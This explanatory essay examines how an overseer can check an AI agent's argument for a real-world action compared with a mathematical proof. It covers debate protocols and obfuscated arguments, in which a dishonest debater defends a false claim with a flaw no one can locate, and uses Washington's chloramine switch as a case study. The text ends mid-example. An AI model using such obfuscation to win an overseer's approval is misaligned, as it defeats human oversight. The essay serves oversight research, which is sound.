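# Why justifications for real-world actions differ from mathematical arguments

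## An agent's case for acting and how it is checked

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as changing software, placing an order or running part of a plant, as well as answering questions. The people responsible for an agent will often want to know why it proposes an action before they allow it. Most research on how to tell whether the agent's argument is good belongs to the field of AI safety. This research borrows heavily from mathematics and the theory of computation, where a weak checker can sometimes verify the work of a much stronger prover. However, an argument that an action will turn out well rests on different kinds of premises than a theorem does.

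### Why the overseer asks for reasons

The *overseer* is the person or system that must accept or reject what the agent proposes. An overseer who could work out the best action alone would have little need for an argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how much a human can do without help. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. There are others the person can't do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, even an answer with an explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system at that level *scalable oversight*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) formulates the requirement as oversight that stays reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

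A recommendation without reasons is not much use to such an overseer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, compare the overseer's position to that of someone who hires a physicist and pays for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Reasons give the overseer something smaller than the whole question to examine. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, write that a user can question a premise, ask for support for an inference, propose a counterexample, or request a test, even when the user could not have produced the argument. They also warn that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The overseer can therefore check whether the argument holds up, but may not learn from it why the agent wants to act.

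How an agent's case can be checked depends on what kind of advantage the agent has over its overseer. Most formal work assumes that the agent can compute more. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also start with a function that maps the current state of the world to the desired action and that a human cannot compute, for instance because it involves long-term planning. But they think the agent's advantage is likely to lie less in computation than in facts about the world that it has learned and humans have not. An agent can write out a long calculation for someone else to follow line by line, but stating a fact it learned from experience does not show that the fact is true. Elizabeth Barnes gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan: a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all the data it has seen, and it is unclear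 how anyone could check that during an argument without going through the data again.

### The parts of a case and the ways to check it

A *case for an action* consists of the premises and inferences that an agent offers to show that someone should take the action. For example, an agent might say, "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running, so take the ferry." A *premise* is a claim that the case relies on, such as the claim that the bridge is closed. An *inference* is a step from premises to a conclusion, here from the two premises to taking the ferry. The inference can fail even if both premises are true, for example if the ferry goes somewhere else.

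Premises usually need support of their own, so an agent's case can be laid out as an *argument tree*. The proposed action is at the root, the claims that support it are one level down, the support for those claims is below that, and so on. The leaves are the claims that the agent supports no further. In the example, "the bridge is closed" might be supported by the leaf "the road authority announced the closure this morning".

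*Flaw-location* means refuting an argument by pointing to one step that is false or does not follow, for example by objecting that "today is Sunday, and the ferry does not run on Sundays." One bad step is enough when the conclusion needs every step. The conclusion may still be true for other reasons, but this argument no longer supports it.

Checkers use *recursive decomposition* to find the bad step in a large argument. They split a claim into subclaims, and keep splitting those until someone can judge each one directly. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the false claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The claimant says that five of them are at most 10 and four are above 10. An opponent objects that only four are at most 10. The claimant then splits the disputed subclaim and says that two primes are greater than 5 and at most 10, while the opponent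 says there is one. The judge checks the five numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rejects the original claim without examining the other fifteen numbers.

The splitting has to stop somewhere. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), every problem divides into a fixed number of subproblems, each of those divides again, and a source of correct answers directly settles the questions at the bottom level. The parties also need a rule for combining the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everybody agrees on that rule at the start. Under the simplest rule, the main claim is true if all the subclaims are. The paper's example, an AI agent that carries out a research project in social science, uses a looser rule, under which a modelling assumption counts as justified if most of the correct published papers in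 the area support it.

*Debate* is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, the overseer, who decides the winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the systems debate where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport needed for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments and leaves out beaches, prices and the weather, on the theory that each side has picked its strongest point. Irving and colleagues intend the method for proposed actions as well as questions, and they suggest one debate per action for a system that acts repeatedly in an environment. Barnes described to Filan how a debate about a plan might look. One copy of a model claims that the plan has good consequences, and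 a second copy objects that the plan would give the model a lot of power. The verdict depends on whether the second copy can substantiate its objection.

A checking protocol is the set of rules for who argues what and how the judge reaches a verdict. It is *sound* if false claims do not win, and *complete* if true claims can win. In the primes example, soundness means that anyone who claims nine loses, however cleverly they argue, and completeness means that anyone who claims eight can win, whatever the objections. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an overseer can get soundness by rejecting every proposal or completeness by accepting every proposal.

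*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines completeness and soundness with numbers *c* and *s*, where 1 ≥ *c* > ½ > *s* ≥ 0.

- Completeness *c*: if the claim is true, an honest debater who defends it wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does.
- Soundness *s*: if the claim is false and an honest debater opposes it, the judge accepts it with probability at most *s*, whatever its defender does.

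The guarantees hold even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing time. If the judge sometimes errs at random, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*. Both definitions require a correct answer to compare the verdict with. Zhang and colleagues state this condition explicitly and exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model.

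Brown-Cohen and colleagues single out one group of the problems that fit their definitions as arguably the most important for safety. In these problems, a model proposes a plan and gives an argument, possibly with many steps, that carrying it out will have the desired outcome. Such an argument is a case for an action, and a real example from the history of public works is easier to examine than an invented one.

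### A proposal to change a city's water

In 2000, engineers at the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the drinking water of Washington, DC, decided to change the disinfectant. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the aqueduct. GAO's *Agencies Have Improved Coordination, but Key Challenges Remain* explains that the aqueduct sells the treated water to the District's water authority, which delivers it to residents, and that a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees both.

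The engineers had been using free chlorine, which reacts with organic material in the water to form by-products, including a group of chemicals called trihalomethanes. Leonnig (2000) reported in *Ammonia to Be Used in Treating D.C., Va. Water*, a Washington Post article published three weeks before the planned change, that studies had suggested a link between these by-products and cancer, and that EPA was lowering the permitted maximum from 100 to 80 parts per billion. The replacement was chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia.

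Suppose now that an AI agent, and not the engineers, had proposed the change, and that an overseer had to accept or reject it. The agent's case has five premises:

1. The by-products of chlorine in the city's water are near the legal limit.
2. Chloramine produces fewer of them.
3. Chloramine keeps the water safe in the pipes.
4. The change is affordable.
5. Nothing else that matters will change.

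The conclusion is that the aqueduct should switch to chloramine. This numbered form is a reconstruction, but the historical record supports the first four premises well. For the first, an EPA fact sheet on the change (EPA, 2007) gives a high quarterly average of 84 parts per billion for trihalomethanes in 1999. That was under the old limit but over the new one, which took effect in December 2001 according to Leonnig and in January 2002 according to EPA's later account. The new limit applied to a running average over a year, so a single quarter at 84 would not have broken it, but the figure shows how little margin the aqueduct had.

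Chemistry supports the second premise, since chloramine is less reactive than chlorine and so forms fewer by-products. On the third, DC Water's *Washington Aqueduct Returns to Chloramine to Disinfect Area Tap Water* says chloramine gives long-lasting protection throughout the District's large network, and EPA adds that it protects better than free chlorine against the regrowth of bacteria in storage tanks and dead-end mains. EPA also describes the technology as relatively easy to install and among the less expensive alternatives. This only compares chloramine with other options, so an overseer would need a budget to judge whether Washington could afford the change.

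The agent added the fifth premise itself, and the closest statement in the record is weaker. Tom Jacobus, the head of the aqueduct, told Leonnig that "Science has shown no evidence that this process is at all risky." Having no evidence of a risk is weaker than knowing there is none. Jacobus had some grounds for confidence, because Fairfax County, nearby in Virginia, had used chloramine for six years, and EPA recognised it as an appropriate treatment. The officials also knew that chloramine kills fish if it passes through their gills and that dialysis machines must remove it before treating patients, and they had notified hospitals and pet shops. A careful agent would therefore state the premise as "nothing else that matters will change, apart from the effects for which we have already made arrangements".

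### What would settle each premise

An overseer would have to verify each of the five premises in a quite different way, even though they look alike when written down.

| Premise | What would settle it | What the overseer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By-products are near the limit | A measurement | Laboratory results from water samples, and the text of the rule |
| 2. Chloramine produces fewer | A study | A comparison of the two disinfectants in similar water |
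| 3. The water stays safe in the pipes | A study in general; a prediction for this network | Results from elsewhere, then bacterial counts after the change |
| 4. The change is affordable | A prediction | An estimate beforehand, the actual bills afterwards |
| 5. Nothing else that matters will change | A claim that the list is complete | A search for effects that the case omits, with no fixed point at which to stop |

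The first premise is the easiest to check. Part of it requires only reading, because EPA published the rule on by-products on 16 December 1998, according to its *Revisions to the Interim Enhanced Surface Water Treatment Rule* (2001). The rest requires a laboratory test of a sample, and an overseer who distrusts the agent's figures can send someone else to take the sample.

A study takes longer, and it shows only what chloramine did in the water the researchers tested. The overseer must still judge whether Potomac water in Washington's network will behave the same way. EPA later estimated that the switch had cut by-products by 47 percent on average. That estimate strongly supports the second premise, but nobody could have had it on the day of the decision. In general, the observation that settles a prediction comes after the overseer has had to answer, and it may never come if the overseer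 says no.

The fifth premise covers every effect of the change, including effects that nobody has thought of. One unwelcome effect would refute it, but each effect the overseer finds harmless only leaves one fewer to worry about. Fairfax County's six years support the premise, but they come from a different system.

Compare a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Let the numbers be *a* and *b*. Since they are even, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
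2. Then *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*.
3. And 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
4. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, *a* + *b* is twice a whole number, so it is even.

The first step applies the definition of "even", the second substitutes, the third is a rule of arithmetic, and the last uses the fact that adding whole numbers gives a whole number. Each step is *settled on inspection*, meaning a checker can determine whether it is correct from the step itself and the material at hand, without new facts from the world. If somebody wrote 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn* in the third line, a critic could settle the dispute by pointing to that line and putting *m* = *n* = 1, which makes the left side 4 and the right side 2. A critic who doubts that by-products are near the limit can point to the premise just as precisely, but settling that dispute takes a measurement. The proof also has no counterpart to the fifth premise,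 since its author does not have to promise that nothing else about *m* and *n* will matter.

Some practical claims can be checked in the way mathematical arguments can. Zhang and colleagues consider an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. The schedule must meet *J* requirements about speakers and rooms, and fixed records show whether it meets each one. If the schedule has a conflict, checking one requirement picked uniformly at random will reveal it with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the AI system that drew up the schedule may be. This guarantee depends on having the complete list of requirements and the records to check them against. An overseer of the disinfectant proposal has no complete list of possible side effects to pick from, and for some of them no record exists yet.

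The researchers who developed debate knew about this limit. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they chose physics puzzles to study fuzzier reasoning. But they avoided questions whose answers could be explained only by pointing to observation. They had tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys, and dropped it because, although videos showed the behaviour clearly, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation for it.

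Much of an agent's case for acting may rest on claims that inspection cannot settle, however finely they are divided. The overseer of the disinfectant proposal can still ask for the premises one by one, divide them into smaller claims and invite a critic to attack the weakest. It is uncertain how much these steps achieve, and which parts of proof checking still work, when the premises are measurements, studies, predictions and a claim that nothing is missing.

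## Finding the false step in a deductive argument

A critic can refute a mathematical proof by finding one bad line in it. This works because proofs and computations have four properties that a case for an action may lack. A small sum is enough to show all of them. Suppose someone claims that the first eight odd numbers add up to 65, and writes out the running total as evidence:

| Number added | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
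|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 26 | 37 | 50 | 65 |

The right answer is 64. The mistake is in the fifth column, since 16 + 9 is 25.

### Why one bad step is enough

If a deductive argument reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its steps must be false, because correct steps never lead from true statements to a false one. A critic can therefore know that a mistake exists without looking for it. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so anyone who remembers that rule knows before reading the table that the total of 65 is wrong and that some column must be wrong.

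A checker can also tell whether each step is correct by inspecting it, as in the proof about even numbers. A judge only has to add 9 to 16 to decide whether the fifth column is correct.

Adding material never makes a correct step incorrect, a property that logicians call *monotonicity*. The equation in the third column, 4 + 5 = 9, remains true whatever anyone writes in the later columns or discovers about odd numbers. The judge can therefore ignore the rest of the table when checking it. If a later column could overturn an earlier one, the judge would have to read the whole table before ruling on any step.

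Finally, doubt does not build up along a deductive chain. If every step is certain, the conclusion is certain, however many steps there are. If instead each step independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 99 percent after eight steps but only 37 percent after a thousand. A critic could then have good reason to doubt the conclusion without having a good objection to any particular step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues encounter this problem when they let the answers at some steps be random. In a computation of *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* in the probabilities can add up to a large error in the final answer.

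### The transcript protocol

Doubly-efficient debate, the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses these properties to save the judge's time. It is doubly efficient because an honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts a contract. One misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every draft in full would be too expensive.

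In the basic version, everyone has the same input *x* and the same program *M*, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Debater A claims that *M* outputs 1 on *x*, and debater B disputes it.

1. A writes out a transcript, which lists what the program writes at each step and ends with the output.
2. B names one position *t* where A's entry is supposedly wrong, together with the entries that the program reads when it computes entry *t*.
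3. The judge reads only those entries, carries out that one step of the program, and accepts A's claim if entry *t* is correct. Otherwise the judge rejects it.

A step may also consult an *oracle*, which answers a question at once and represents human judgement in the model.

In the sum, B names the fifth column. The judge adds 9 to 16, gets 25 instead of A's 26, and rejects the claim. B must name the column where the mistake first appears. The sixth total is also wrong, since A has written 37 and it should be 36. But if B named that column, the judge would add 11 to A's previous total of 26 and get 37, so A would win.

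One check is enough whether or not A's claim is true. If the claim is true, an honest A writes the true transcript, and every entry passes, whichever position B names. If the claim is false, the true transcript ends in 0 but A has to write one that ends in 1, so the two must differ somewhere. At the first difference, all the earlier entries match the true run, so A's entry does not follow from them. An honest B finds this position by running the program and comparing the results with A's transcript. The protocol therefore achieves completeness *c* = 1 and soundness *s* = 0, as defined earlier, as long as the program and the oracle involve no randomness.

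The protocol relies on B to find the error, because a judge who checked one step at random in a million-step argument with a single error would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

For a computation of *T* steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, because each runs the program once. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and asks the oracle a fixed number of questions however large *T* is. The logarithm comes from the debaters having to write down positions in the transcript. A position in a transcript of a million steps takes 20 binary digits.

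Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which A never hands over a whole transcript. A states what the program has in memory halfway through, B says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the disputed half. In the sum, A would say that the total after four numbers is 16, and B would dispute the second half. A would then say that the total after six numbers is 37, and B would dispute the steps from 16 to 37. Finally, A would say that the total after five numbers is 26, B would dispute the step from 16 to 26, and the judge would check it. Eight steps take three rounds, and a million take about 20. The judge's work in this version grows with the program's memory, because A has to write out all of the memory at every halfway point.

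B can play either version only by rerunning the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key limitation of their results is that the debaters must be able to produce reasoning that a human could check by reading all of it, given enough time. In everyday use, after training, no human takes part, and the system accepts A's output unless B points out a flaw. B's silence is therefore treated as evidence that A is right, which is reasonable only if B would have found a flaw if there were one.

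### Two arguments about a large number

The critic who remembers the rule about odd numbers knows that some column is wrong and can find it by checking eight additions. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider what happens when there are too many steps to check. Their example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes and has 2,048 binary digits. Its makers chose it to be hard to factor.

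The honest debater answers yes and shows it with a primality test, which can prove that a number is composite, meaning not prime, without finding a factor. One simple test relies on a theorem of Fermat's that if *p* is a prime other than 2, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. For example, 91 looks prime to many people. Since 2¹² = 4096 = 45 × 91 + 1, 2¹² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91. And 2⁹⁰ is seven factors of 2¹² times 2⁶, so it leaves remainder 2⁶ = 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite. The calculation doesn't use the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. The honest debater does the same with RSA-2048 and adds a proof that the test is never wrong when it reports that a number is composite.

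The opponent claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the opponent only has to rule out the numbers up to that point. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the opponent picks some number *X* in that range and makes two claims:

1. There is no factor below *X*.
2. There is no factor between *X* and the square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The honest debater knows from the primality test that it isn't, so they know one claim is false, but they can't tell which.

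An honest debater who could always identify the false claim could factor RSA-2048. The opponent can defend a claim that an interval contains no factor by splitting the interval in two and claiming that neither half contains one. Each time the honest debater identified the false claim, the range containing the smaller prime factor would halve. That factor is less than the square root of RSA-2048, which is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 answers would leave only the factor itself.

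The opponent can make the same complaint about the honest argument: "One of the steps in your proof is wrong, but I don't know which." The judge then faces two long arguments, and each side admits that any particular step of the other's is probably correct. Spot checks hardly help, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the opponent's. If the opponent's argument had a million steps and one were false, a hundred random checks would have a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

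An *obfuscated argument* is one known to contain a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort. Questioning the opponent may not help, because the opponent may not know where the flaw is either.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The proof behind Fermat's test is short enough for a patient reader to check every line, and applying the test to RSA-2048 takes about two thousand squarings, each followed by a division. The opponent's claims cover more numbers than any computer could try. So the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would have been easy to find, whereas a factor would not. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases where the honest debater has no such argument to offer. The correct argument may be as long and fragile as the incorrect one, or the honest debater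 may trust it because of experience with many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a judge during a debate.

### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano came to this worry through debates between people. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other a wrong answer, before a judge who knew less physics than either. The team recruited judges through Positly, an online service for finding study participants. The early judgements were poor, seemingly at least partly because of inattention and weak critical reasoning. The team then screened candidates with five critical reasoning questions and a quiz of physics problems much easier than those in the debates. It accepted people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one of the easy physics problems wrong. It required a wrong physics answer because a judge who could solve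 the debate problems alone would not have resembled an overseer who depends on the debaters.

Under the debate rules, both sides stated their claims and objected to each other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. The team developed these rules by blocking one dishonest tactic after another. Some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team let the opponent question a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to that phrase. Debaters could also keep repeating a question so that the debate never reached something the judge could decide, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next. A separate person, who didn't see the debate, answered questions about what the problem meant.

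None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could be constructed for every physics problem they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node of the argument tree. At the early splits, it was unclear even which half contained the flaw.

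The honest arguments were not much easier to handle. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial trees for correct answers. One had around 30 nodes and was less than half written out. The other had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The disagreements at the leaves were also small. The largest in the first tree was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

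Such small differences can decide whether the argument holds, because the conclusion depends on every leaf. If a tree had 20 independent leaves and each was 96 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 44 percent. If every leaf were certain, the conclusion would be certain too. To tell these two arguments apart, the judge would have to notice a difference of four percentage points in each leaf, on subjects the judge does not know well.

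There is little evidence of how often this happens. The researchers describe their experience and show examples, but they don't report how many debates the wrong side won by this tactic. A reader who asked under the post whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The tactic was less obviously useful in debates without fixed rules, since a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse the judge. Still, the experiments make it credible that a skilled person can often build an argument for a false claim in ordinary physics that an equally skilled opponent cannot refute.

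Nobody has since eliminated the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses it by giving the two debaters different roles. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies protocols with a single prover instead of two debaters, still cites it as a limitation of debate.

### What debaters with limited time can establish

Debate was originally meant to handle arguments far too large to write down. If every claim in an argument tree splits into two and the tree is 100 levels deep, it has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, or more than 10³⁰. A debate follows a single path down the tree, so it visits only 100 splits. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with modest computing time could use such debates to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

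That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. An unlimited critic can evaluate the entire tree in advance, so it always knows which branch contains the flaw. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have this power, but they had hoped that an AI system could use its own concepts to steer towards the flaw without evaluating everything. After the experiments they called this hope overly optimistic, and concluded that with bounded debaters one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

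The reasoning is fairly simple. If the argument is too large for the critic to go through and contains a single flaw, the critic may find it only by luck, so the judge learns little when the critic finds nothing. If the argument is small enough for the critic to go through, the other side could have written it out in full and had a machine check every step. In the language of complexity theory, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the class MA. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. MA is named after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it:

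- If a claim is true, there is a written proof of polynomial length that a checker with polynomial time, who may also make random choices, accepts with probability greater than 2/3.
- If a claim is false, the checker accepts any purported proof with probability less than 1/3.

The transcript protocol stays within this limit. A writes out the whole computation and B reruns it, so the judge has much less to read, but the debaters still can't prove anything they couldn't have written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some other protocol could always give an honest debater an efficient strategy, even when no transcript is short enough for a human to check.

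Some large arguments can be checked by sampling because they tolerate errors. Suppose an argument fails only if at least a tenth of its steps are wrong. Then fifty random checks would find a wrong step in a failed argument more than 99 percent of the time. A single false step ruins a proof, so a critic needs to find only one, but a long proof may contain only one, and random checks could easily miss it.

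Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are either small enough or robust enough for an overseer to check by looking for a false step. An expert may have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer and still be unable to write an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence and lets them check every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they often trust those concepts because of experience. When experts spell out the same reasoning for a layperson, it can become so long that they might no longer notice an error in it.

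### Trust in published proofs

A fair objection is that real mathematics doesn't live up to this picture either. Mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, and they use theorems they have never checked themselves. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Alfred Kempe, for instance, published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood didn't show that the proof was wrong until 1890. If even mathematicians rely on reputation and on the absence of known objections, a proof may seem to differ from a practical case only in degree.

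When mathematicians want to, they can remove most of their dependence on critics to find flaws by writing a formal proof. An *informal proof* is written for other specialists, while a *formal proof* spells out every step in a language with fixed rules, so that a program can check all of them. Lean is a widely used language of this kind.

Formal proof would also end the stalemate over RSA-2048. The honest debater could formalise the theorem behind the primality test and have the machine do the calculation. The opponent could not formally prove the opposite, because a false statement has no correct proof. However, a claim without a formal proof may still be true, because formal proofs take work to produce and many correct proofs exist only informally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised one of their main theorems in Lean, mainly to learn the language. They advise readers who are unsure to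 trust the constants in the Lean version, which differ from those in the paper.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians an unusually large set of proofs to check when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it is sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. By late November about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A smaller release in August was easier to trust because every result came with a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results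 with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on a company's website, describes the ten results in that release.

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A reader could confirm the error from the text alone. Reports differ on who found it. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

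Nobody knows how many errors remain in the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. He is in a similar position to the honest debater in the physics experiments, who was sure that an argument contained a mistake but could not say where. In this case, though, nobody put the mistakes in on purpose or knows in advance which conclusions are false.

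The search is slow even for specialists. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that one of them had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have let readers start with the results that needed the least checking, but checking the others would have taken as much work.

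Lean confirms only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement says what the mathematicians meant and that nobody has added an extra assumption. The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, so the Lean check did not verify the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

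A critic can't find a flaw in an argument they haven't seen. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians have to trust the company or suspend judgement.

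So mathematicians do rely on trust, but they usually trust that somebody has carried out a check, or could. A reader who doubts an informal proof can ask for the missing steps, and a reader who doubts a Lean proof can compare the formal statement with the intended one. These checks may take years, and for some arguments longer than anyone has, but they need only the text, the definitions and enough time. The same is true of the claims about RSA-2048, because its digits determine its factors, and a fast enough computer could find them without any new information about the world. A faster computer would not help with the by-products in Washington's water, which somebody has to measure.

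## Arguments that a further truth can overturn

No discovery about odd numbers will change the fact that 4 + 5 is 9, but a new fact can undermine the case for taking the ferry. The bridge is closed and the ferry is running, so the traveller reasonably concludes that they should go to the dock. If they then hear that the ferry is full, the two premises are still true but no longer give them a good reason to go.

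An argument is *deductively valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An argument is *defeasible* if its premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but could be true while the conclusion is false. A *defeater* is a further truth that removes this support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that people reason about everyday matters from generalisations that hold only for the most part.

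Logicians call this kind of inference *non-monotonic* because, unlike a step in a proof, it can fail when someone adds a premise. Its conclusion only has to be true in nearly all the situations where the premises hold, or in the most normal of them. In most situations where the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, a traveller can cross by ferry. Adding the premise that the ferry is full limits the argument to a smaller group of situations, in which the traveller cannot.

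### Mathematics as the model for all arguments

Pollock writes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that philosophers traditionally held that good reasoning had to be deductively valid. He says that philosophers began to question this view in the 1960s and that it is now thoroughly discredited. Stephen Toulmin had already attacked it in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), where he distinguished analytic arguments from substantial ones.

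Suppose an inspector has tested the tap water in every house on a street and found no lead. It follows that the water at number 12 has no lead, and anyone who repeated the tests would test number 12 too. Toulmin calls such an argument *analytic*, because checking the grounds for the general statement includes checking the conclusion. If the inspector concludes that the water on the next street has no lead either, the argument is *substantial*, because someone could repeat every test without checking the conclusion.

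Toulmin complained that philosophers had taken the analytic arguments of mathematics as the model for every field, although most arguments are substantial. He thought law was a better model. His own layout of an argument includes a *rebuttal*, a condition under which the usual rule does not apply. He took this partly from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out in 1949 that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Hart also noted that a judge has to decide using only the facts that the two parties present, which are incomplete. The judge of a debate between AI systems also has to rely on the incomplete facts that the two sides present.

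*Toulmin's Analytic Arguments* (2010), a conference paper, argues that Toulmin's distinction is unclear and that his layout does not depend on it. That may be right, but an overseer doesn't need a sharp boundary between the two kinds of argument. To know whether locating flaws is enough, the overseer has to ask whether a further truth could remove the support for the conclusion. The definition of monotonicity makes that question precise without Toulmin's terms.

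### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock calls a reason *conclusive* if it logically entails its conclusion and *prima facie* if it only creates a presumption in its favour. He describes two ways to defeat a presumption. Suppose someone concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, such as the decorator's word that the wall is painted white. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion in this case, such as a red lamp shining on the wall, which would make even a white wall look red. The lamp means that the wall's appearance no longer shows its colour, but it isn't evidence that the wall is not red.

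An agent can sometimes outweigh a rebutting defeater with more evidence for its claim. More evidence of the same sort does not help against an undercutting defeater, since a hundred people who see the wall under the red lamp know no more about its colour than one does. In the disinfectant case, Fairfax County's six years with chloramine supported the claim that the change would do no harm. A study linking chloramine to an illness would have rebutted that claim. If the overseer had learned that Fairfax County's pipes were made of a different material, those six years would have been weaker evidence, and so would any further years there.

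Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting works. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) discusses an objection by Scott Sturgeon, who holds that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what the original conclusion rests on. If he is right, an overseer who does not know why an agent really expects a good result may learn of an undercutting defeater without realising that it matters.

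### The requirement of total evidence

A defeater can leave every premise of an argument true and every step in good order. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, shows this with a patient called John Jones:

1. Nearly everyone with a streptococcal infection recovers when treated with penicillin.
2. Jones has a streptococcal infection and has received penicillin.
3. So it is practically certain that Jones will recover.

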